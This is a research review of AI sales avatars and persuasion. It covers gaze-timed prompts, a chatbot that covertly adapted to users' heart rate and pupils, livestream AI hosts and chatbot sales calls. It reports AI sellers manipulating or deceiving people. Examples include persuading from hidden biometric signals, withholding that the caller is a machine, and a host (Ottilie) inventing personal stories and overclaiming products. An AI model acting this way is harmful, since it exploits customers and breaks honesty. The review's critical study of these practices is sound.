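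The avatars were also primitive by current standards. They looked like cartoon characters, moved their lips only loosely in time with their words, and took seconds to reply, whereas people in conversation take about 200 milliseconds. Similarity might matter more with a convincing avatar.

Earlier experiments had conflicting results on whether people are persuaded more by a speaker of their own gender. Lim and colleagues cite one in which students changed their views on campus security more after meeting a virtual agent of their own gender, and another in which speakers of the opposite gender were more persuasive. This evidence is too inconsistent to support matching a sales avatar's gender to the customer's.

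A subtler method is to blend the customer's face into the salesperson's. Jeremy Bailenson and colleagues tested this on voters in *Facial Similarity between Voters and Candidates Causes Influence* (2008), blending participants' photographs with those of politicians. In a national sample of Americans, people preferred an unfamiliar candidate whose picture contained some of their own face, and they did not notice the resemblance. A week before the 2004 election, blended photographs of George W. Bush and John Kerry influenced independents and weak partisans but not strong partisans. In a third experiment, party and policy mattered more than facial similarity.

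A sales avatar is more like the unfamiliar candidate, because the customer has no opinion of it yet. But the customer does have an opinion about the price, which may outweigh a faint resemblance much as party did for voters. The participants also saw still photographs, and nobody seems to have run a large replication with a talking avatar and a product for sale.

An advertiser could go further and show the customer herself with the product. In *Self-Endorsing Versus Other-Endorsing in Virtual Environments* (2011), Sun Joo Ahn and Bailenson found that people preferred a brand more when their own image endorsed it than when a stranger's did. A related experiment cited by Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn found that people exercised more after watching a virtual version of themselves exercise. But brand preference is easier to change than spending, and here too there seems to be no large replication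 with real purchases. The customer is also more likely to notice her own face in an advert than a trace of it in somebody else's, and she may then wonder how the shop got it.

An avatar can also resemble the customer in how it moves, by copying their gestures. Experiments on this mimicry need sensors, unlike experiments on faces, which need only a photograph.

### What the virtual shop adds

The virtual space might help to sell a sofa even if the avatar doesn't. In the living-room experiment, people with headsets enjoyed themselves more than people at a screen (5.8 out of 7 versus 5.2), were more curious and lost track of time more. They also pressed slightly fewer buttons before choosing a sofa (4.5 versus 5.0). Bigne and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and the difference is significant only in a one-sided test, so it is weak evidence that immersion makes shoppers less thorough.

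The largest body of evidence comes from a meta-analysis of 126 independent samples, totalling 36,386 people, in Li's doctoral thesis, *Immersion and disillusion*. Li sorts the features of virtual and augmented reality into four kinds: immersion, vividness, interactivity and presence (the sense of being there). Immersion had the strongest link with what happens before a purchase, vividness with the purchase itself, and presence and interactivity with what happens afterwards. According to Nordqvist (2026), in *What virtual shopping tools can change before and after a purchase*, Li and four colleagues published this work in the *Journal of Retailing*.

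These links are associations, because the statistical method behind them starts from correlations in earlier studies. A correlation between immersion and wanting to buy can arise in more than one way. For example, a woman who already loves a sofa will probably walk around it for longer and may then report that she felt immersed, even though the headset didn't cause her enthusiasm. Nordqvist warns that the patterns don't guarantee a shop more sales or fewer returns. The researchers added three experiments, which tested some of the effects in particular settings.

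The associations also can't be attributed to avatars, because a shop can be immersive, vivid and interactive without one, as when a phone displays a sofa in the customer's living room. An avatar might add to the sense of presence, as Lim and colleagues' health coach did, but it wouldn't necessarily produce whatever was associated with presence in the 126 samples. A tool for turning the sofa round and an avatar that talks about washable covers are both interactive, but they may influence the customer for different reasons.

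The thesis also combines data from 47,831 property auctions held with real money and an online experiment. Li found that VR previews made bidders willing to pay more. The previews seem to work by making people feel that the property is already theirs, and the effect is stronger when they face more competition. Auction records alone can't rule out that agents make VR tours of the more attractive homes. The experiment helps here, though its bidders risk much less than people who are buying a house.

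Immersion can harm the seller later. In three other experiments, Li found that augmented reality raised customers' expectations. When the product then disappointed them, they felt more regret and were more likely to return it. Evidence that other people liked the product reduced this problem. The furniture shop could therefore sell many sofas that look perfect in the headset, but have many of them returned.

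Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *VR retailing*, found that when shoppers could do little with the product, immersive VR raised purchase intentions more than an ordinary on-screen version did. A headset may add less if the on-screen version already lets customers, for example, open a sofa bed and change its fabric.

### Whether shoppers suspect an AI seller less

An avatar might arouse less persuasion knowledge than a human salesperson does, if the customer thinks of it as a machine that wants nothing.

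*AI vs. Human Streamers* (2026) tested this idea in two experiments on livestream shopping, in which a host demonstrates products on video, answers viewers' questions and urges them to buy. The first experiment varied whether the host was an AI or a human and how hard the host pushed. When the host pushed hard, with time limits and scarcity warnings, for instance, people saw less intent to persuade in the AI than in the human, and were then less suspicious and more willing to buy. The difference was smaller when the host sold gently.

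The second experiment kept the hard selling but varied whether the host used an independent seller's account or a brand's official one. The AI's advantage was larger on the independent seller's account. Humans who sell independently usually live on commission, so viewers can easily suspect their motives. On a brand's own channel, viewers expect promotion from any host. The furniture shop's avatar sells on the shop's behalf, so being an AI would probably help it less than it would help an independent influencer's avatar.

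Both experiments measured intentions to buy, not purchases. The evidence that perceived intent leads to suspicion, and that suspicion affects intentions to buy, also comes from questionnaires. Someone who dislikes a host may answer negatively on all three measures, which would make one answer look like the cause of the next.

Earlier studies that the paper cites found that viewers rate AI hosts as less warm, authentic and credible than human hosts. A seller would thus have most reason to use an AI host for pushy promotions, where customers look for a motive rather than warmth. Looking for that motive in the host would mislead them, because the software earns no commission but the company that writes its instructions keeps the profit.

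The two parts of an avatar's appeal may also conflict. If people trust an AI seller because it seems to have no interests of its own, a more human face and voice could make them suspicious again. Testing this would take an experiment that varied both how human the avatar looked and how hard it sold. The livestream experiments compared AI hosts only with people, and the four avatars in the packaging experiment had no product of their own to sell.

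## Experiments on agents that respond to the customer's body

The simplest way for a sales avatar to respond to a customer's body is to copy it. When the customer tilts her head, the avatar tilts its own a few seconds later. The software needs only the head-motion data that every VR headset produces, and doesn't have to guess what she feels. In other experiments, software tracks people's eyes to decide when to ask them a question, or passes their heart rate and pupil size to a chatbot that argues with them. All these experiments measured opinions, ratings or forced choices, and none measured sales.

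### Copying the listener's head movements

People tend to think more highly of someone who copies their gestures, as long as they don't notice. Psychologists call this the chameleon effect. Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee automated the copying in *Digital chameleons* (2005). According to the British Psychological Society, 69 students put on a VR helmet and saw the head and shoulders of a virtual speaker, who talked for 195 seconds about a proposed campus security policy. For half of the students, the speaker repeated the student's head movements four seconds late, and for the rest it repeated those of the previous participant.

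The experiment used a yoked control, in which both speakers moved like a real person but only one copied the listener's movements. Students whose movements the speaker copied found it more persuasive and rated its character more highly. They also tended to keep it in view, while some of the others turned away at times.

However, the researchers left the eight students who noticed the copying out of the analysis, which weakens the comparison. All eight came from the group that the speaker copied, which lost nearly a quarter of its members as a result. If people who notice the copying find it creepy, leaving them out makes it look more effective than it would be in a shop, where such people are also customers.

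*Detecting digital chameleons* (Bailenson, Yee and colleagues, 2008) examined when people notice that their movements are being copied. In one experiment, people tried to tell another human from a computer by a single kind of movement. When the computer copied them, they did worse than chance, so they tended to mistake it for the human. In another experiment, an agent copied people's head movements in all three directions of rotation. People were more likely to notice when the agent moved like a mirror image than when it copied them without mirroring or answered one kind of movement with another.

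Later attempts to reproduce the persuasive effect have had mixed results. Zhang and Healey rebuilt the experiment with full-body motion capture in *Human, Chameleon or Nodding Dog?* (2018). Their virtual speaker copied the listener's nods, replayed an earlier listener's nods, or reproduced the movements of the actor who recorded the speech. Listeners rated all three about equally persuasive. The comparison with the actor would matter most to a shop, because a shop that didn't copy its customers would use a well-animated avatar, not one that replayed someone else's nods.

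Measurements at Queen Mary also suggest why copying may fail. Speakers and listeners nod differently, so a speaker who copies a listener's nods moves like a listener. In natural conversation, the two people's nods coincided no more often than expected by chance. But in another experiment there, with a virtual speaker that gave richer non-verbal cues, listeners agreed more with a speaker that copied them.

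Copying can also backfire. At Radboud University in the Netherlands, 117 people sat in a virtual supermarket and talked for 10 to 15 minutes with VIRTUO, a character presented as wanting to learn about ketchup, light bulbs and other groceries. A hidden experimenter triggered its recorded lines. For some participants, VIRTUO mirrored their head movements two seconds late, turning to its left when they turned to their right, so that both faced the same side of the room. For others, it turned to its own right when they turned to theirs. For a third group, it repeated the previous participant's head movements.

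People liked VIRTUO significantly less when he copied them anatomically, matching their left with his left, than when he replayed somebody else's movements. They liked him slightly more when he mirrored them, but the difference was not statistically significant in the planned analysis (p = 0.20). Some tests that the researchers added after seeing the data favoured mirroring more, but such tests are weaker evidence. A programmer who confused left with right could therefore make a sales avatar less likeable than one with no access to the customer's movements.

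### Asking at the right moment

A salesperson also has to decide when to ask for the order. Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, tested whether the moment of asking can change the answer. Participants in London heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and then saw two answers on a screen, "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". The software had secretly picked one answer at random as its target.

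An eye tracker followed participants' gaze. Once they had looked at the target for a total of 750 milliseconds and at the other answer for at least 250, both answers vanished and the program prompted them to choose. If they had not met this condition after three seconds, the program prompted them anyway.

Twenty people chose the target 58.2 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected by chance. In a second test, 21 people could also answer before the prompt, and those who waited chose the target 55.4 per cent of the time. Nobody suspected a link between the prompts and their eye movements. Where they looked last mattered more than how long they had looked at each answer in total.

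The program never changed the question, the answers or the arguments for them. Pärnamets and colleagues suggest that portable eyewear could time approaches to shoppers in the same way. In the sofa example, the avatar would wait until the customer's eyes had settled on the more profitable of two sofas, then ask, "Shall I order that one?"

These figures exclude the trials in which time ran out, which makes the effect look larger than it was. Suppose a woman is certain that murder is never justifiable, and the software's target is "sometimes justifiable". She glances at the target, then looks at the other answer until the three seconds are up. Excluding her trial removes a choice against the target. If the target is "never justifiable" instead, her gaze soon triggers the prompt and her choice counts as a success. The software would then seem to influence her even though she had already made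 up her mind.

Newell and Le Pelley raised this objection in 2018 after running their own version of the experiment. They found an effect on some judgements about what people saw, but the effect on moral judgements disappeared when they included every trial. Falandays and Spivey then ran a preregistered replication, publishing their plan before collecting the data, and reported it in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements* (2020). They suspected that Newell and Le Pelley's participants had held firmer opinions on the original statements, so they first picked 36 moral statements on which students were almost evenly split.

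| Experiment | People | Chose the target, time-outs excluded | Chose the target, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pärnamets and colleagues, no early answers | 20 | 58.2% | 53.8% |
| Pärnamets and colleagues, early answers allowed | 21 | 55.4% | 53.3% |
| Falandays and Spivey, moral statements | 56 | 62.7% | 52.3% |
| Falandays and Spivey, other questions | 56 | 65.7% | 49.0% |

The right-hand column is the fairer test, because the software picked its target before anyone had looked at the answers. It shows an effect of two to four percentage points on moral questions and none on the others. Even the 52.3 per cent result is uncertain, because it was statistically significant in a simple test but not in one that allowed for differences between people and between statements (p = 0.087).

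Falandays and Spivey also simulated the decision with a drift-diffusion model, which treats choosing as a gradual build-up of evidence for one option over the other. At each moment, the evidence for the option that someone is looking at changes by

d(A₁ − θA₂) + W,

where A₁ is the value of that option, A₂ is the value of the other one, d is the speed at which evidence builds up and W is random noise. The number θ (theta) lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the value of whatever the person is not looking at.

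Suppose, with invented values, that θ is 0.3 and a customer values two sofas equally, at 1 each. Whichever sofa she looks at gains 0.7d at each moment, so she is more likely to choose the target if she is asked after looking at it for longer than at the other. If she instead values one sofa at 2 and the other at 0.5, the better sofa gains 1.85d at each moment she looks at it. When she looks at the worse one, the evidence for it changes by (0.5 − 0.6)d, or −0.1d, so she still moves further towards the better sofa. In this model, the timing of the question influences undecided people but has little effect on people with a clear favourite, which fits the difference between the replications.

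Even a small effect could be profitable. If two sofas are equally popular and one earns the shop 100 euros more, raising its share from 50 to 53 per cent is worth 3 euros per customer. But the participants had to choose one of two answers within seconds, whereas a customer can say she hasn't decided or leave without buying. An early question may also annoy her, which none of these experiments could measure.

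### A chatbot that received heart rate and pupil size

Copying and timing do not change what an agent says. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Xiaoyan Wei and colleagues at Adelaide University tested whether bodily signals can help an AI choose its words. Of the known experiments, this is the closest to a sales avatar that reads its customer.

Twenty-four people aged 18 to 40 wore a VR headset with a built-in heart-rate sensor and cameras that measured their pupils. They rated their agreement with 20 statements about AI ethics, education, the cost of living and social media, and chose four topics they had clear opinions on. They then talked about each topic for six to eight minutes with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot always took the opposite side and had to argue in no more than two sentences at a time.

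In two of the conversations, the chatbot received data on the person's heart rate and pupils after each reply. It also had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt without mentioning the signals. In the other two it received neither the data nor these instructions. The headset looked and felt the same throughout.

Participants had their first two conversations, one with sensing and one without, before they knew that the chatbot could use their signals. The experimenter then told them that it would read their heart rate and pupil size, and they had another conversation of each kind. During the second conversation without sensing, they therefore believed that the chatbot was reading these signals.

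| Measure | Without sensing | With sensing |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness before people knew (1 to 7) | 2.33 | 3.75 |
| Persuasiveness after people knew (1 to 7) | about 1.9 | about 2.2 |
| Opinion moved towards the chatbot | 12 of 46 conversations (26%) | 25 of 47 conversations (53%) |
| Opinion moved away from the chatbot | 6 | 6 |
| Replies containing a question mark | 92% | 68% |

While people didn't know about the sensing, it raised the chatbot's rating by 1.42 points on the seven-point scale. Allowing for sampling error, the true gain could be from 0.66 to 2.17 points. The average rating rose from unpersuasive to nearly neutral, still below the middle of the scale.

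The figures for changes of opinion combine the conversations before and after people knew, but exclude three in which the person started with a neutral rating and so had no side to leave. With sensing, opinions moved an average of 0.57 points further towards the chatbot, with a margin of error from 0.06 to 1.07. People also reported slightly more negative feelings after the conversations with sensing, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. A shop that wants customers to come back would have to weigh those feelings against any extra sales.

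### Whether the chatbot was really reading people

The chatbot may have become more persuasive without gaining any accurate information about the person. The data it received were crude. For each turn, it got the standard deviation of the person's heart rate and pupil size, along with the resting average of each. A standard deviation shows how much a measurement varied but not whether it rose or fell, so a heart that sped up by eight beats a minute during the chatbot's argument could give the same number as one that slowed by eight. Each standard deviation also covered the whole turn, from when the chatbot's message appeared to the end of the person's reply, so it could not show which words had caused a reaction.

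Wei and colleagues ran a preliminary test to check that the chatbot would use such data. Four researchers compared replies without knowing how the chatbot had produced them, and judged whether it was adapting to an emotion. They saw adaptation in 251 of 252 judgements when the chatbot had both the data and the instructions, in 15 per cent when it had only the instructions, in 3 per cent when it had only the data, and in 7 per cent when it had neither.

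So the chatbot visibly adapts when it is given numbers and told to interpret them. It would presumably adapt just as visibly to someone else's numbers, such as a standard deviation from the previous participant. A chatbot instructed to infer a state may also answer with more confidence or warmth than one without that task. The test shows that the chatbot's replies changed, but not that they suited the person better.

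Bailenson and Yee used a yoked control for head movements in 2005. This experiment also needed a control group in which the chatbot received a stranger's signals, with the same instructions in both groups. If the chatbot were equally persuasive with those signals, the gain would come from the instructions, and a seller could get it without sensors. The comparison would need more participants than this experiment had. If matching the signals to the participant accounted for half of the 1.42-point gain, and ratings varied as much as they did here, about 50 participants would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If it accounted for a quarter, about 200 would be needed.

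The question marks in the table suggest that the instructions may have worked by making the chatbot ask fewer questions. It put a question in nearly every reply without sensing, but made more plain statements with sensing, and those conversations were 0.77 turns shorter on average. For example, it asserted in one reply with sensing that relying on AI tools weakens students' independent learning, while in one without sensing it asked whether art has value only if humans make it. Listeners may well rate an assertion as more persuasive than a question, regardless of how their pupils respond. Wei and colleagues regard this as a possible explanation, which their data can't confirm or exclude. A seller could easily test it by telling an ordinary chatbot to ask fewer questions.

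The topics could also have affected the result, because each person discussed a different one in each conversation and some opinions are easier to shift than others. But the average shift only fell from 0.57 to 0.54 points after adjustment for the strength of people's initial opinions and the order of the conversations. That makes the topics a less likely explanation than the instructions.

GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and a newer model could give a different result. It might make better inferences from the same signals, or be so persuasive without them that they add little.

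The experiment also differs from a sale. Wei and colleagues left out an avatar because a face would have affected how people judged the conversation. Participants could not buy anything. The chatbot argued against opinions that people already held, whereas a customer looking at a sofa often has no firm opinion of it and may want to be convinced. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the conversations that changed the most minds were not the ones that got the most signatures, so a shift of half a point on an opinion scale may not predict a purchase.

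Other recent systems that give bodily signals to LLMs are meant to help their users. Wei and colleagues list systems that support people under stress, give advice on sleep or discourage excessive phone use. A 2026 system measures sweat-gland activity and mouse movements to decide when to offer help with a survey. Users of these systems have usually chosen or accepted the help, and the systems are not designed to win an argument.

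### How the body reacts to persuasion

Reading a customer's body can improve a pitch only if her body reacts differently to pitches that suit her and pitches that don't. Engineers have hoped to use such differences since at least 2006, when *Communication and Persuasion Technology* proposed measuring variation in the timing of a person's heartbeats and the pitch of their voice, so that future systems could sense emotions and choose a persuasion strategy to match. *Physiology-based personalization of persuasive technology* (2022) likewise recommends feedback loops that use bodily measurements to improve a system's model of its user.

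Hanne Spelt, then at Philips Research in Eindhoven, and her colleagues ran a series of experiments to look for physical reactions to persuasion. They found that the body responds, but they did not find a signal that a seller could use to decide what to say next.

Spelt, Westerink and colleagues (2022), in *Psychophysiological Reactions to Persuasive Messages Deploying Persuasion Principles*, showed 56 people messages about looking after their teeth. The messages used four tactics: scarcity, commitment, the example of other people and the advice of authorities. Sensors recorded heart activity, breathing, sweating and facial muscle activity. These readings differed between the messages and rest, but the four tactics left no distinct patterns. The reactions also did not clearly show which tactic a person was most susceptible to. An avatar that tried scarcity and then authority could not rely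 on such readings to tell which worked better.

People who were generally harder to persuade, according to a questionnaire, showed stronger reactions in their sweat glands and in the muscle used to smile. This casts doubt on the idea that a visible reaction means interest, because a customer who smiles and sweats during the pitch may be among the least inclined to accept it.

The group also tested whether sensors can detect when a pitch becomes too pushy. In *Psychophysiological Measures of Reactance to Persuasive Messages Advocating Limited Meat Consumption* (2019), frequent meat-eaters watched a video that urged them to eat less meat. One version ordered them to change, and the other stressed that the choice was theirs. The forceful version produced more reactance, the urge to resist when one's freedom seems threatened. People who watched it reported more anger and felt more pressured.

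Participants' heart rates rose by an average of 1.3 beats a minute during the messages compared with rest, but the forceful wording had no significant effect on any of the bodily measures. Those measures alone did not significantly predict how much reactance people reported. Participants' intention to eat less meat, which the researchers had asked about a week earlier, explained 11 per cent of the differences in reported reactance. Adding two heart measures raised this to 20 per cent, but with only 56 people, neither was quite significant by itself. Unexpectedly, people whose hearts sped up more tended to report less reactance, so an avatar that backed off when a person's pulse rose might have backed off from people who felt less reactance.

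Neither video changed people's attitudes or intentions, so this experiment could not show how the body responds to successful persuasion. *Exploring physiologic reactions to persuasive information* (Spelt, Asta and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment in which 70 people watched another video about eating less meat and were more inclined to do so afterwards. Arousal again rose during the video, and it was higher in people whose motives were further from the message.

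A seller could use that result to recognise a customer who starts out opposed, but the customer will often have already said that 1,900 euros is too much. These experiments also compare averages across people, which might hide consistent reactions in some individuals. A shop could look for those reactions, but it would need to pitch to the same person dozens of times, which is more realistic for groceries than for sofas.

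Heart and brain measurements may be more useful before the sale than during it. In laboratory tests, they helped predict how effective an advert would be. A company can use such tests to pick one good advert for everybody, without needing sensors on its customers.

### What changed when people learned about the sensing

In the Adelaide experiment, ratings of the chatbot fell sharply once people knew it could read their signals. The average persuasiveness ratings for the four conversations, in order, were 2.84, 3.24, 1.96 and 2.12, after adjusting for whether sensing was on. The advantage of sensing shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, which could be chance.

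Persuasion knowledge would explain the fall in ratings. People who know that a chatbot is watching their pupils have a reason to distrust a reply that seems to fit them. But everyone learned about the sensing at the same point, halfway through, so tiredness or boredom with being contradicted could also have caused the fall. The timing makes this somewhat less likely, because ratings had been rising slightly before the announcement and dropped immediately after it.

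Tiredness should also have affected both kinds of conversation about equally, but the rating fell by roughly 1.5 points with sensing and by less than half a point without it. Knowing about the sensing may have cancelled its advantage. The announcement could also have lowered both ratings towards the bottom of the scale, which would have narrowed the gap because the rating without sensing started at 2.33 on a scale that begins at 1 and had little room to fall.

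Although the ratings differed between the two halves, the experiment found no significant difference in how far people's opinions moved towards the chatbot's. With only 24 people, it could not rule one out. In the bookshop experiment, too, the chatbot kept most of its influence on choices despite a "Sponsored" label and a warning. *Sensed but Not Told* cites a similar finding that labels on AI-made social media posts changed what people believed about the posts' origin but had little effect on whether they engaged with them. A shop or a regulator that looked only at customer ratings could therefore misjudge the effect of a notice about the sensors.

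A general announcement also does little to help people understand what the avatar is doing during a conversation. A customer who knows that the headset measures her pulse still can't tell whether the avatar mentioned instalments because of her pulse, because of something she said or because it mentions them to everyone. One participant in Adelaide said that, after the announcement, they knew the chatbot was using their signals but couldn't really tell during the chat what it was doing with them.

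## What sellers and platforms have deployed, and with what effect

Retailers have already deployed AI sellers without emotion sensors. In China, they use computer-generated hosts, known as digital streamers, to present goods in livestreams. In June 2025, an avatar of Luo Yonghao, an entrepreneur and livestream seller, sold over 55 million yuan of goods (about $7.7 million) in a broadcast of more than six hours on Baidu's shopping platform. The broadcast drew more than 13 million views, according to TechNode. In several categories of food and electronics, the avatar reportedly outsold Luo's own debut in May.

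These figures don't show how much the avatar added to sales. Luo was already famous, and an avatar of him was news. The total is also gross merchandise value, which usually includes orders that customers later cancel or return. Measuring the avatar's effect would require comparing its sales with sales of similar goods by a human host or with no host.

### What digital streamers did for 328 products

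*AI-Powered Digital Streamers in Online Retail* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison with data from a fashion retailer on Tmall, one of China's largest shopping sites. The retailer used digital streamers for 72 products, human streamers for 74 and no streamer for 182, according to UBC News' *AI salespeople aren't better than humans… yet*. The researchers compared sales of all 328 products before and after the digital streamers arrived.

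The products without a streamer show how sales would probably have changed anyway. Suppose a dress sold 100 times a week before it had a digital streamer and 130 times a week afterwards. If sales of similar dresses without a streamer rose from 100 to 126 in the same weeks because spring had come, the streamer accounts for only four of the 30 extra sales.

Human streamers raised sales significantly, but digital ones did barely better than no streamer. The retailer chose which products got which host, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised one. It accounts for some dresses always selling better than others, but if the retailer gave its human hosts the dresses that were about to come into fashion, those hosts would look more effective than they were.

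The researchers then ran a randomised experiment with a new online grocery shop on Tmall. They started with a simple cartoon-like avatar and added features that made it look more human (form realism) or behave more like a human (behavioural realism). Answering viewers' questions live had the largest effect, raising the number of items sold by 25 per cent and revenue by 86 per cent. A lottery with prizes for viewers raised items sold by 17 per cent and revenue by 70 per cent. A more human voice and better looks helped less. The digital streamers sold as well as human ones only when they answered questions live.

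If the number of items sold rose by 25 per cent and revenue by 86 per cent, average revenue per item rose by about 49 per cent (1.86 ÷ 1.25). Viewers who could ask questions may have been more willing to buy expensive groceries, though in a new shop a few large orders could also have raised the average.

### What an answer is worth

Other companies have tested AI assistants that answer questions but have little or no face. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant in Online Shopping* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a five-day trial on a large Asian livestream platform in February 2021. Human hosts did the selling, but half of the 132,199 customers also had an AI assistant, a small icon that monitored the comments and waved when it detected a request, such as one about a coupon. Customers could then tap the icon to chat privately.

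*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied a chatbot that answered customers' questions before a purchase, in any language, on an international shopping platform in autumn 2023. Customers in the comparison group got an automatic message that no service was available, which was the platform's normal practice.

A more recent trial, *Selling in the Wild* (2026), compared Javo, a sales model trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, with GPT-5.2. Both had the same interface, tools and product information. An independent sales trainer spent 14 hours writing instructions for GPT-5.2, as long as Javo's makers had spent writing Javo's.

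| Trial | Compared with | Effect of the AI seller |
|---|---|---|
| Livestream assistant (Wang and colleagues), 132,199 customers | The same platform without the assistant | Orders +3.0%, spending +11.0%, return rate −12.6% |
| Pre-sale chatbot (Fang and colleagues), 44,614 customers | A message that no service was available | Sales +16.3%, returns no worse |
| Javo (*Selling in the Wild*), 100 websites, 14.8 million visits | GPT-5.2 | Purchase rate +21.6% among visitors who engaged |
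| Javo, same trial | No agent | Revenue per visitor +10.0% |

The chatbot's 16.3 per cent gain is measured against turning customers away. The livestream assistant's effect is measured against a human host who was already talking to viewers, which may be why it added so much less to orders. Allowing for sampling error, the assistant's true effect could be a rise in orders of anything from almost nothing to 6 per cent, and a fall in the return rate of about 3 to 22 per cent.

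The fall in returns is still good news for honest sellers, because an assistant that talked people into things they didn't want should have raised the return rate. In a separate experiment by Wang and colleagues, 150 people watched a video of a livestream and imagined shopping in it. Those whose video included the assistant felt better informed and less uncertain about the product, but also more interrupted.

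Wang and colleagues suggest that the assistant helped most with new products, which have no reviews yet, and with popular hosts, who can't answer everybody. Orders rose by about 5 per cent for new products and 2 per cent for others, but chance could explain this gap, as well as the gap between popular and other hosts. Customers who used the assistant bought much more than the comparison group, and those who ignored it bought less. These differences probably reflect which customers ask questions more than any effect of the answers.

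The Javo result needs more caution. The trial's author, Benjamin Tannenbaum, works for Aiso, a company with commercial ties to Javo. The 21.6 per cent figure covers only visitors who engaged with the agent. If one agent's opening line attracted keener shoppers than the other's, the two groups would have differed before any selling began. The comparison with no agent covers all visitors, so it avoids this problem.

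None of these systems took biometric measurements of customers. To justify such measurements, an avatar would have to outperform one that simply answers questions well, and no published field trial has compared the two.

### China's shopping festival in 2026

By November 2026, AI assistants were routine on China's big shopping sites. For Double 11, the country's largest online sale, Alibaba put its Qianwen model into the Taobao marketplace, JD.com used its assistant Dongdong throughout, and the video platform Douyin added the chatbot Doubao to its shop, according to Xinhua's *AI深度赋能2026年“双十一”* (2026). Radar Digital's *Singles' Day 2026* (2026) reports that chatbots accounted for about 5 per cent of purchases on Douyin in October. Some of those customers would presumably have bought the same things without a chatbot. Double 11 sales grew by only 2.4 per cent in partial results.

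Tmall's president, Liu Bo, told Xinhua that AI can detect what customers want before they say so, and that it shifts online retail from satisfying demand to creating it. In his example, a keen hiker asks an AI about sore knees, it suggests that the hiker may lack certain nutrients, and the hiker buys a supplement. The AI needs no sensor here because the hiker has typed the question. Liu said that such recommendations lead to purchases noticeably more often than untargeted adverts do, but this does not show that the supplement helps the hiker's knees.

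Customers seem to want AI to advise them more than to buy for them. Industry research cited in Yicai Global's *Growing AI Use Marks This Year's Double 11 Shopping Gala* (2026) found that more than 60 per cent of Double 11 shoppers were willing to try AI for comparing prices and filtering products, but few were comfortable letting it place orders.

Voice sales agents are spreading too. The Japanese appliance chain Yamada Denki ran one in its online shop for two weeks, and about 30,000 people used it. PYMNTS's *AI Voice Agents Take Over the Retail Sales Floor* (2026) reports that 92 per cent of survey responses after the conversations were positive. People who gave up halfway may not have filled in the survey, and the figure doesn't measure sales.

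### Telling customers that the caller is a machine

In *Machines versus Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to sales calls from human workers or from a chatbot with a fixed script. When the chatbot did not reveal that it was a chatbot, it sold as well as experienced workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it said so at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7 per cent.

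Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, and their calls were shorter. The researchers concluded that these customers thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, even though it was just as competent. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* explains that the company also tried disclosing the chatbot later, either after the conversation or after the purchase. Later disclosure reduced the negative effect, which gives sellers a reason to delay it.

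In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, by contrast, warning readers that the chatbot would promote some products had at most a modest effect. The readers already knew they were talking to a chatbot, so the warning told them only about its purpose. They had also come to choose a book, whereas the financial company's customers had answered a call from a stranger and could hang up on a machine without being rude.

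The figure could well be smaller today. Customers with more experience of AI reacted less strongly even in 2019, and current voice models don't need a fixed script. An avatar in a headset also differs from a voice on the phone because its appearance may show that it's artificial. Customers would recognize a cartoon salesman as artificial before it spoke, but they might not recognize a photorealistic one.

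### How much emotion a seller should show

Records of human hosts offer some guidance on what a sales avatar's face should do. For *A New Livestream Retail Analytics Framework*, Neeraj Bharadwaj and colleagues used software to detect six emotions on hosts' faces in 99,451 livestream sales pitches, then matched the pitches with actual sales. All six emotions, including happiness, were associated with lower sales, most strongly in the middle of a pitch.

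The software here read the seller's face, not the customer's. This avoids part of the problem with inferring feelings, since viewers also see only the host's expression. But nobody assigned the expressions at random. A host who notices that nobody is buying may smile harder, so smiling could accompany poor sales without causing them.

A 2026 study of more than 12,900 pitches in 1,308 livestreams supports this. QUT (2026) reports that hosts who often switched between emotions got more likes and comments but sold less, apparently because the changes distracted viewers from the product. Viewers' questions and comments kept attention on the product and were associated with higher sales.

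An avatar that changed its expression whenever the customer's face changed would switch emotions often. If these results carry over to avatars, it might be entertaining but sell less than one with a calm face, and a company that trained its avatar to maximise likes might reduce its sales. The American Marketing Association's *Livestream Retailers Why Hosts Should Sell with a Poker Face* (2021) nevertheless predicts that sales bots will express and return emotions to nudge customers towards a purchase.

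*Ottilie* (Chen, 2026) describes a virtual host, now in use, that was built to sell skincare in Chinese livestreams and adapts its manner to viewers' comments. Software sorts each comment into one of four types and picks a tactic to match. The host answers questions with product advice, presents praise to the rest of the audience as a testimonial, responds to doubt with sympathy and evidence, and answers insults with a joke. It starts replying about 1.6 seconds after the comment.

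When a viewer asks for a face cream, Ottilie may answer with an invented story about using one itself. Chen regards this as a tactic that skilled hosts use to build trust. In a test, about 14 per cent of Ottilie's answers contained product claims that went beyond the catalogue, a lower share than for any of the rival models. Chen's company, ModelsLive, now runs Ottilie unattended in English on the streaming site Twitch, where it promotes the company's own product. The evaluation relies on ratings by people and by another AI model, so it doesn't show whether Ottilie sells more.

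### What shopping transcripts can show

Millions of people now ask general assistants such as ChatGPT what to buy, but the transcripts contain little evidence of whether the advice persuades them. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, another paper by Tannenbaum, covers 317 stored conversations from 2023 to 2025. In 67 distinct conversations, someone sought help with a purchase, and the assistant offered options or places to buy in 52 of them. Eighteen contained a later message from the customer about the same purchase, and in none did the customer report buying anything, promise to buy or drop the idea.

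People may still have bought something, since someone who likes the sound of a hotel can close the chat and book it elsewhere. A researcher also needs order data to link the advice to a purchase, and a comparison group to show that the advice caused it.

The sample also has flaws. Three-quarters of the conversations concerned lodging, travel or leisure, and a single AI assistant labelled them without a human check. Aiso, which owns the data, sells brands help with their visibility in AI answers, so it benefits if such answers seem important. However, this particular result does not help its business.

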